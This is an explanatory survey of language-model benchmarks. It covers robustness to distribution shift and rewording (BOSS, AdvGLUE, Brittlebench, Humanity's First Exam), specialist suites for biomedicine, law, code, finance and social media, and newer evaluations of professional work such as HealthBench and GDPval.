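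Across the suite, small fine-tuned models usually did best on familiar data, while large prompted models did better on most of the new datasets. Exceptions included the entailment dataset WANLI, where fine-tuned T5-base scored 63.32 and text-davinci-003 scored 53.32.

Yuan and colleagues also tested five training methods meant to improve robustness. Only one, FreeLB, helped on more than half of the datasets, and the gains were mostly small. On AdvCivil, models that scored higher on ordinary comments tended to score lower on the altered ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to rely on shortcuts, which the alterations removed.

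### Unfamiliar to which model?

"Out of distribution" has a fairly clear meaning for a fine-tuned model because researchers know which dataset they trained it on and can compare other datasets with it. They cannot make that comparison for a prompted model such as text-davinci-003, because its developer has not disclosed the huge amount of public text it learned from. Most test datasets also come from public text, so Amazon reviews and tweets are unlikely to be new to the model.

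Large models may therefore score better on BOSS because they generalise better, or because their training text already covered the supposedly new data. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that the only shift anyone can confirm for such models is one of time, which means testing on data released after the training text was collected. Yang, Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the definition as an open question. A test on recent text, however, goes out of date when a developer trains a new model, and a product review from this year may closely resemble one from five years ago.

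*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states the assumption that both of its datasets are out of distribution for the models tested. Gupta and colleagues had slightly better grounds for assuming this about Mistral-7B, since its release information indicated that its instruction data left out the standard training sets. That makes it less likely that the model had been trained on the tasks, but it could still have been trained on the same kinds of text.

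Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama-style models themselves for *Lost in Inference*, so they could search the training text for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in five entailment datasets. Nearly every ANLI question contained at least one match, as did large parts of MNLI and SNLI, probably because the creators of these datasets took their passages from public sources. The overlap had almost no effect on the scores. The models seem to have been trained on much of the text without learning the answers, so although their scores were not inflated, they did not measure performance on unfamiliar text.

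### Large models' scores and whether developers report them

ANLI has the longest record of results from large models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported in 2020 that every version of GPT-3 except the largest scored at about chance, 33%. The best fine-tuned model in Gupta and colleagues' 2023 study got 49.6% on the third and hardest round. A year later, Madaan and colleagues found that even the best of their six models, which included the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, did not exceed 70% on it. They tested base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and had them choose an answer letter directly. A model that reasons before it answers might do considerably better, so 70% is a poor guide to how models perform in 2026.

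AdvGLUE is now also a test for prompted models. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for checking the safety and security of language models, prompts a model with 576 AdvGLUE questions and measures the share it answers correctly.

The platform also includes AdvGLUE++, which applies the word attacks to three newer models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. Attacks on models that generate text may work better against other such models, in which case the original AdvGLUE overstates their robustness.

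Researchers who study robustness still use these benchmarks. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ and BOSS, and *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to test compressed models.

Developers have shown much less interest, at least up to 2024. Madaan and colleagues wrote that GPT-3's was the only release paper for a large language model to report an entailment benchmark, but *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which introduced a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, also gives results for ANLI and HANS. This one additional exception does not make ANLI a standard benchmark, and the statement by Madaan and colleagues covers only entailment, up to November 2024.

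## Testing robustness by rewording existing questions

Researchers can rarely say what counts as unfamiliar text for a model trained on much of the public internet. Rewording existing questions avoids this problem. A researcher rewords or reformats a benchmark question without changing the correct answer (a semantics-preserving perturbation), then compares the model's answers to the two versions. A reliable model should get both versions right or both wrong.

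TextFlint and AdvGLUE also alter existing questions, but AdvGLUE keeps only the alterations that made particular models answer wrongly. Most newer rewording tests keep every alteration that passes a check that the meaning is unchanged, so they better show how often an ordinary change affects a model's answers.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an early study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best. Another early study, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, found that paraphrasing the instructions changed how the models ranked.

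### Brittlebench's fifteen changes

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built a program that can apply 15 changes, divided into four groups, to any text benchmark.

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typing errors, dropped common words, split words, merged words, runs of extra spaces, spaces around punctuation |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
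| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | Different vocabulary, different sentence structure, or free rewording |

The team used eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are GSM8K (school maths) and HumanEval (programming).

Typing errors and missing words could make a question unanswerable, so the team checked the four riskiest changes. A change passed if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions and passed all but five (99.8%). Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

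A question can pass this check and still look little like what a user would write. By default, the program gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error, far more than most people make. The check also covered only six benchmarks, presumably the multiple-choice ones. On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, mainly because models copied the broken words into their code. A program with a space inside a variable name will not run, so it is debatable whether these changes left the task the same.

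### Separating difficulty from sensitivity to wording

A model's results vary because some questions are harder than others, and because the same question can get a right answer in one wording and a wrong answer in another. Brittlebench separates these two sources of variance. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, D the question and P the wording:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

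Romanou and colleagues calculate a model's brittleness from two terms. The first measures how much the model's average score on each question differs from question to question. The second measures how much its results vary between wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions. Brittleness is the second term divided by the total. To score a model on several benchmarks, they add up each quantity across the benchmarks before dividing.

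Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each, and gets 4, 4, 2 and 0 of the wordings right. Its accuracy is 10/16, or 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Wording affects only the third question, which has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance within a question is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625, so brittleness is 0.0625 / 0.234, or 27%. The other 73% comes from differences in difficulty between questions.

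Because brittleness is a share of the total variance, it can make a good model look bad. A model that answered four wordings of each of four questions and got only one of the 16 answers wrong would have a brittleness of 80%, because no question was consistently hard for it. A model that guessed at random would also score as very brittle.

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. It accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but less on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, arguing that models now have such similar knowledge of these subjects that they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA's questions are difficult, so the models may have been guessing more.

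### How much accuracy the changes cost

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost to the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
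| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from adding quotation marks around prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The drop is in percentage points and amounts to half of the model's original accuracy. When prompts included solved examples, the same quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 27.3 points.

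Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most accuracy to runs of extra spaces (6.5 points) and lost 4.3 points to typing errors. Padding with spaces raised its score by 1.5 points. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typing errors and was the only model in the table that paraphrasing harmed much.

GPT-5's results are a poor guide to its normal performance because the team ran it with minimal reasoning. Even on the unaltered questions, it scored below Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The estimates are also too imprecise to show whether GPT-5 or Opus is more robust to word-level changes. The 95% confidence interval for the largest drop from such changes runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Opus.

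Paraphrasing the questions barely lowered most models' scores, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on all three kinds of paraphrase than on the original questions. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Rewordings by real users could be harder.

Brittlebench also ran each model only once per condition. Models, particularly those that companies run on their own servers, can give different answers to the same prompt. Brittlebench counts this variation as sensitivity to wording, so its brittleness scores are upper limits.

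### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from how the answers were marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and answer format but not the question. The answers were marked in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options or extracted the answer by fixed rules. The other method used a language model to judge whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

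On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average rank correlation between templates, for four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, the correlation was about 0.96 with either method, because the conventional marking program could already recognise equivalent expressions.

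Brittlebench probably has some of this problem. It counts a multiple-choice answer only if the model puts it inside a specified tag. When the prompt included solved examples and quotation-mark padding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below chance, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. A wrong format matters if another program has to read the answer, but it does not show that the model misunderstood the question.

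A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 in the same paper excludes questions whose answers the program could not extract. Typing errors, dropped words and extra spaces lowered the model's scores by an average of 2.8 points in this analysis, compared with 5.1 in the main results. This analysis also gives larger benchmarks more weight, so answer formatting may explain only part of the difference.

Individual answers remain unstable even with better marking. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions, each answered under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The figure for GPQA-Diamond was 48%. Average scores can therefore be steady even when many individual answers change, as also happens with compressed models.

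### Strict, expected and any-wording accuracy

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report three scores that make this instability visible:

- Strict accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording.
- Expected accuracy is the average share of wordings it gets right.
- Any-wording accuracy is the share of questions it gets right in at least one wording.

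The model that got 4, 4, 2 and 0 wordings right has a strict accuracy of 50%, an expected accuracy of 62.5% and an any-wording accuracy of 75%. An ordinary benchmark uses one wording per question, so the model could score either 50% or 75% on it, depending on how the third question was phrased.

Adding wordings can never raise strict accuracy or lower any-wording accuracy, so comparisons between models are fair only if the number of wordings is similar.

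The study tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions that required a written answer. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the team discarded any that were too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. The models always output the most likely next token, to limit random variation. The table gives some of the results for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions.

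| Model | Original wording (%) | Strict (%) | Expected (%) | Any wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 35.7 | 16.9 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 51.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2 | 44.1 | 61.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 81.8 | 69.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 |

For each model, the expected score is within four points of the score on the original wording, so the usual single-wording test estimates average accuracy fairly well. It is a poor guide to reliability. GPT-4.1 got 76.3% of the original questions right but only 58.5% in every wording. (For GSM8K, the paper gives two different strict scores for GPT-4.1, 70.0% and 87.2%, so its strict results for mathematics are harder to use.)

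Faghih and colleagues also report a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the paraphrases. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% by either method, but its mismatch rate was 23.1%. The study has a third category for questions the model declined to answer, so a mismatch can also be a switch between a wrong answer and no answer. The paper's other figures imply that about half of the mismatches were of this kind and the rest involved a correct answer.

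Faulty paraphrases also cause some of the instability, especially in the strongest models. On GSM8K, human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of paraphrases. When the team kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, agreement rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Strong models make so few mistakes on GSM8K that a few bad paraphrases can account for much of their apparent inconsistency.

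The team interprets any-wording accuracy as a measure of what a model knows but does not always retrieve. To help models use that knowledge, the team had seven models write their own paraphrases of each question before answering. Six gave more correct answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but most of those six also gave more wrong answers because they declined fewer questions. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, and its wrong answers from 48.3% to 76.3%.

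### Whether model rankings hold

A benchmark with unreliable scores could still be useful for comparing models if rewording lowered every model's score by a similar amount. In Brittlebench, a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Rankings seem to have been much more stable in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so roughly 95% or more of the pairs of models kept their order.

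The two results are compatible. Lunardi and colleagues' models had average scores from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart for paraphrasing to reverse their order. Brittlebench's six models included three versions of Qwen3 within six points of each other and two large Llama models within two points. Brittlebench also counted any change in the order, even a single swap between neighbouring models, which lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94.

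The effect on model rankings also depends on the kind of change. In Brittlebench, with no solved examples, the average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, but only 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Rewording therefore has little effect on a comparison between a strong model and a weak one, but a lead of one or two points is much less reliable, particularly if the test uses only one prompt format.

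Lunardi and colleagues did find that the scores themselves usually fell. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original questions than on typical sets of paraphrases. This may be because the models had seen the original questions in training. The drop was slightly more common on older benchmarks, which would fit this explanation, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant.

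Perfect consistency can be worthless, as it can on Winogender, SuperGLUE's test of gender bias. Four of the 34 models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, each close to 25%, which suggests that they chose the same option every time.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test that combines altered questions with repeated attempts. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The variants test the same skill but may have different answers, so the benchmark does not test rewording alone.

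Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these results, the team estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% on this measure of consistency.

| Model | Single attempt (%) | All 16 answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
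| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and 97.5% correctly on all four attempts, so repeating a question rarely changed the result.

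Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half came from questions that it got right on only some attempts. This second half would look like sensitivity to wording in a study with one run per condition, such as Brittlebench.

Different models also tended to fail on the same question in a family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant but few on the other three questions. Some variants may therefore be harder for models in a way that the manual check of the questions missed.

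The team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and more than half include an image, so the results do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The nine best models got all 16 answers right on 83% to 97% of text-only families and 64% to 89% of families with images. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, but Kelly and colleagues did not ask them to answer the variants or repeat their answers, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

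### Whether stronger models are more stable

Most of the evidence suggests that stronger models are more stable. Among the models with at least 16 billion parameters that Lunardi and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how small changes to a prompt alter the way its parts combine to influence a model's output. Across 50 open models, larger size, fine-tuning and solved examples in the prompt all reduced sensitivity.

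More accurate models have fewer wrong answers that rewording could correct, so some of this improvement might only reflect their higher scores. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that each model got right in the original wording. On TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 failed on most wordings of 13.2% of these questions, compared with 5.8% for GPT-4.1. On SimpleQA, the figures were 41.5% and 11.3%. This suggests that the newer model was more stable as well as more accurate.

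Reasoning before answering helps with some tasks. It cut Qwen3 32B's mismatch rate from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500, but the rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA, perhaps because reasoning cannot supply a fact the model does not know. In Humanity's First Exam, more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

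Typing errors and other word-level changes are the main exception. Romanou and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea that scale solves the problem, and the table supports them for these changes. The largest drop was 9.3 points for Qwen3 4B and 7.5 for Qwen3 32B, a small improvement for a model eight times the size. Step-by-step reasoning also helped Claude Opus 4.5 very little, reducing its average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points. By contrast, padding lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than two points and most of the open models' scores by much more.

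Newer models have become more consistent on Humanity's First Exam. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right 49.7% of the time, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so 73.7% of the time. But that test does not include misspelled or padded prompts, and the two commercial models in Brittlebench are from 2025, so neither study shows whether the best models of late 2026 still lose accuracy when prompts contain typing errors.

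## Tests for specialist fields, social media and academic text

A model that answers consistently however a question is worded may still know little about medicine or law. SuperGLUE doesn't test for this because it excludes tasks that need specialist knowledge. Researchers in several fields therefore built their own suites, most of the early ones modelled on GLUE, with existing datasets, an average score and a leaderboard.

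### BLURB, a suite for biomedical research

Before 2020, developers of biomedical models mostly tested them on different datasets, so it was hard to tell which training method worked best. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) asked whether a biomedical model should start from general text or learn from biomedical text alone. To compare the two approaches, they assembled BLURB (Biomedical Language Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark), which has 13 public datasets covering six types of task.

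Most of BLURB's text comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, though its drug-interaction dataset draws mainly on DrugBank, a database of medicines. BLURB contains no clinical notes. *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Peng, Yan and Lu, 2019) introduced an earlier suite, BLUE, which has four datasets of clinical notes and six drawn mainly from research papers. Gu and colleagues argued that clinical notes and research papers differ too much to share a benchmark.

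In BLUE's own results, the total score doesn't show a difference that would matter to a hospital choosing a model. Peng and colleagues trained one model on PubMed abstracts and another on abstracts plus clinical notes, and the models' total scores were almost equal, at 82.2 and 82.3. When the clinical and research datasets are averaged separately, adding the notes raised the clinical score by about 1.5 points and lowered the research score by 0.7.

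BLURB uses the labels that came with its datasets, and the quality of those labels varies. Two pharmacists marked the drug interactions in one dataset, and a cancer researcher with more than 15 years' experience labelled another. For reports of clinical trials, crowd workers labelled the training abstracts, while people with medical training labelled the test abstracts. That is a sensible way to save money, because a mistake in the test labels affects every model's score. The dataset on genes and diseases relied partly on software for its labels. If a sentence mentioned a gene and a disease but an archive did not list that sentence as evidence of a link, the pair counted as unrelated, so some answers marked wrong may be correct.

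Gu and colleagues also simplified the tasks. One of their sources, BioASQ, includes questions that call for a list or a summary, but they kept only the yes/no questions for BLURB because the others would have required extra engineering.

BLURB averages the scores within each of its six types of task and then averages the six results. A plain average of all 13 datasets would have favoured models that are good at finding names, because five of the datasets test that. The table compares BERT with PubMedBERT, a model of the same size that Gu and colleagues trained only on PubMed abstracts.

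| Type of task | Datasets | BERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find names of chemicals, diseases, genes and so on | 5 | 83.0 | 86.1 |
| Find the participants, treatments and outcomes in a trial report | 1 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| Identify relations, such as one drug affecting another | 3 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| Rate how similar two sentences are | 1 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| Sort cancer abstracts by topic | 1 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
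| Answer yes/no questions from an abstract | 2 | 61.0 | 71.7 |
| **BLURB score** | **13** | **76.1** | **81.2** |

This weighting creates a new imbalance, because the similarity task has only 20 test pairs but makes up a sixth of the score, and BioASQ has only 140 test questions but makes up a twelfth. These 160 items account for about 60% of PubMedBERT's lead. Gu and colleagues averaged ten training runs on each of these datasets, which reduces the noise from training, but 20 pairs are still too few to be a good sample of biomedical English. Their conclusion still holds, because PubMedBERT beat BERT on all 13 datasets. One likely reason is PubMedBERT's vocabulary, which includes "naloxone", the name of a common drug, as one word, while BERT breaks it into four meaningless pieces.

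### Where other fields get their texts and labels

Hospitals cannot freely publish their patients' records. *CBLUE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a Chinese medical suite of eight tasks, avoids this privacy problem mainly by including very little of what doctors write about patients. The only part of the hospital records it uses is the final diagnosis, which contains no personal details. The rest of the data comes from textbooks, a register of clinical trials, patients' questions on the internet and search-engine queries. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also anonymised the data, and each provider's ethics board reviewed it.

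Three to five medical experts labelled each item in CBLUE. Humans averaged 77.1 and the best model 70.0, but humans scored no higher than 67 on three of the eight tasks. Experts evidently disagree about these three tasks, so a very high score on them would partly mean that a model had learned the labelling conventions. A Chinese medical model scored 67.9 on CBLUE, below ordinary BERT's 69.1, which is a reason not to generalise from PubMedBERT.

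Tests are easier to build for law, because courts and governments publish their documents and often label them. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) adapted SuperGLUE's criteria but favoured tasks that need expertise, which SuperGLUE had excluded. In one of its seven datasets, a model reads the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and predicts which articles of the human rights convention the court found a state had violated. In another, it predicts the topics that the EU's Publications Office assigned to a law. Professionals had already supplied the answers for both datasets as part of their work.

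LexGLUE splits most of its datasets by date, so models train on older documents and are tested on newer ones, which matches how they would be used. It also leaves out rare categories. Its contract dataset originally had about 12,500 types of clause, and LexGLUE uses only the 100 most common. That makes the task manageable for newcomers, but lawyers may want a program to find the unusual clauses.

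Existing code is another easy source of answers for programming tests. In *CodeXGLUE*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) compiled 14 datasets for 10 tasks, such as completing a line of a program or finding a bug. For translation between Java and C#, they paired 11,800 functions from four open-source projects that exist in both languages. They left out two other projects because of licence problems.

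One of CodeXGLUE's tasks, searching for code that matches a description, also tests robustness. When the team replaced the names of functions and variables with placeholders such as "arg0", the CodeBERT model's score fell from 0.869 to 0.507 on a scale where 1 means that the right program always comes first. The programs' logic had not changed, so CodeBERT must have relied heavily on the names.

In finance, new test suites keep replacing older ones. *FinBen* (2024) describes FLUE, from 2022, as a pioneering suite with five tasks, including judging the tone of financial news. FLARE then added the prediction of share prices. FinBen combined 35 datasets for 23 tasks, according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). *BizFinBench* (2025) and *MultiFinBen* (2025) followed. Some datasets outlast the suites. FinQA, which tests calculations based on company reports, is in both FinBen and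 MultiFinBen, so its scores may be more useful for comparing models over time than any suite's average.

BLURB is the closest to a standard, at least for small biomedical models. *LinkBERT* (2022) introduced a model that scored 84.3 on it, directly comparable with PubMedBERT's 81. Developers of general-purpose models seldom report scores on any of these suites.

### Social media

Social media posts are short, informal and full of slang, and their subjects change quickly. *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) combines seven English classification tasks from earlier contests. A model must identify a tweet's sentiment, its emotion, the emoji its author used, the author's stance on a subject such as abortion or climate change, and whether the tweet is ironic, hateful or offensive.

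Twitter's rules limited how many tweets the team could share. For the emoji task, they released 50,000 for training and validation, about a tenth of what entrants in the original contest had used, so scores on this version are not comparable with scores from the contest.

The best model was RoBERTa with further training on 60 million tweets. It averaged 65.2, compared with 61.3 for ordinary RoBERTa and 61.0 for a version trained only on tweets. On BLURB, by contrast, training on specialist text alone worked best. The amount of text may explain the difference, since the tweets contain about a fifth as many words as the abstracts used to train PubMedBERT.

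TweetEval also shows how quickly such tests can become outdated. On hate speech, the best model scored 77.8 on the validation tweets and 52.3 on the test tweets, mainly because the two sets came from different periods and covered different topics. An older and far simpler type of network than RoBERTa scored 52.6 on the test tweets.

UMSAB, the eight-language benchmark that *XLM-T* (2021) introduced, has only one task, sentiment.

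*SuperTweetEval* (Antypas, Ushio and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond classification with tasks such as finding names, answering questions about a tweet and rating how similar two tweets are. Its 12 datasets contain 255,170 tweets. One task tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two tweets from different periods. "Delta", for example, could mean a place or a variant of the coronavirus. The emoji task offers 100 choices instead of 20. In 2023, prompted models generally performed poorly, and models specialised in tweets were more competitive.

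Newer tests require the kind of analysis a company or researcher might want. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados, 2026) has 470 questions about collections of 10 to 1,000 posts from TweetEval and SuperTweetEval, such as what percentage of the posts express both sadness and anger. Models were good at detecting whether a collection contained any angry posts but worse at counting them. Beyond about 500 posts, the open-weight models did much worse on every type of question, and the commercial ones had difficulty with numbers.

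These results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026, because Shi and colleagues chose cheaper models, such as GPT-5.4 Mini, and did not let them reason before answering. The answer key also depends on the original labels, so a model could count perfectly and still be marked wrong because it disagreed with the annotators about which posts were angry.

*SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 17,869 queries across eight tasks, giving them eight tools for searching and analysing about 9.2 million social media posts. The tasks include detecting events, identifying misinformation and predicting how a user will react to a post. Most of the 13 models scored below 70 on most tasks, and below 50 on detecting events, summarising them and identifying misinformation. The newest models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, are from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

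TweetEval is the nearest thing to a standard benchmark for social media. Antypas and colleagues describe it as one of the field's de facto resources and Shi and colleagues call it well established, although Jose Camacho-Collados co-wrote both papers and TweetEval itself. Recent work on large models uses a variety of tests, and as of 2026 there is no standard one that most developers of these models report. *RedOne* (2025), which introduced a model for social networks, used SNS-Bench and SNS-TransBench, while *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested tasks such as writing posts and judging whether two texts have the same author.

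### Academic text

The main successor to SciDocs is SciRepEval, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2022. It has 24 tasks in four formats: classifying papers, predicting a number such as a citation count, ranking papers by similarity, and search. Like SciDocs, it tests embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a document. The team found that a single embedding per paper did not work equally well for all four formats, and that training a separate one for each format improved results.

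SciRepEval is useful to people who build search engines or recommendation systems for papers. But chatbots usually provide no embeddings, so their developers have no SciRepEval score to report. Later suites suit chatbots better. SciRIFF (2024) has 54 instruction-following tasks, including summarising papers and checking claims against them. LitSearch (2024) has 597 requests for papers on a given subject, all in machine learning and language processing. Neither has become standard for general-purpose models, whose developers more often report GPQA. Its hard science questions test knowledge and reasoning but do not require a model to read a paper.

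### From labels to exams

GPQA is part of a wider move from labelling tasks to exam questions. Exams suit prompted models because the questions make sense without thousands of labelled examples. They are also easy to mark, and researchers can compare models' scores with people's.

Medical benchmarks were already changing when *LinkBERT* reported results on both BLURB and MedQA-USMLE, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The questions often describe a patient's symptoms and ask for a diagnosis. PubMedBERT got 38.1% of them right, when guessing would get 25%. Google's Med-PaLM reached 67.6% in December 2022 and its successor reached 86.5% the following May, so a very hard test was nearly solved in little more than a year.

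The older tasks remained hard despite high exam scores. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023) tested ChatGPT on up to 1,000 questions from each LexGLUE dataset, and ChatGPT's average score was below 50%. This score may understate its legal ability, because ChatGPT had only a short description of the labels, while a fine-tuned model learns each dataset's labelling conventions from thousands of examples.

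The exam results were open to dispute. OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test that US lawyers must pass to practise. In a 2024 re-analysis, Eric Martínez pointed out that the comparison group included many people who had already failed at least once. He estimated that, compared only with people who passed, GPT-4 was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

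LegalBench (2023) is meant to show which parts of legal reasoning a model can do. Lawyers and other contributors designed or adapted 162 tasks and sorted them into six types, including spotting a legal issue, recalling a rule and applying it to facts. A model might know a rule and still apply it wrongly, which a single exam score would not show. Most of the tasks are short and have a fixed answer, so LegalBench tests parts of a lawyer's work more than the whole job.

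### From exams to professional work

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It grades written replies, which are closer to most real work than multiple-choice answers. It has 5,000 conversations about health, most of them synthetic. Doctors wrote criteria for judging the reply to each conversation, and 262 doctors took part in the project. A reply might earn points for telling someone to call an ambulance, or lose points for recommending a dangerous dose. A language model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

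Suppose a reply can earn 8, 5 and 7 points for three good features and lose 6 for a dangerous one. A reply with the first two good features and the dangerous one gets 8 + 5 − 6 = 7 points out of a possible 20, or 35%. Good advice can therefore offset a dangerous mistake in the same reply. At the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 32%. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, GPT-5 reached 46% in August 2025.

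MedHELM, a 2025 project led by Stanford University, started from the jobs that doctors and hospitals need done. It lists 121 tasks in 22 groups, which 29 clinicians reviewed, and uses 35 benchmarks to cover the groups. In the original study of nine models, DeepSeek-R1 won the largest share of head-to-head comparisons, 66%. Models did best at writing clinical notes, scoring 0.73 to 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 1, and worst at administration, scoring 0.53 to 0.63. Some of the benchmarks use real hospital records, which makes MedHELM more realistic than BLURB or CBLUE. Those benchmarks remain private, so outsiders cannot rerun all of MedHELM.

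OpenAI's GDPval (September 2025) covers 44 occupations, including nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks in the public set, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December.

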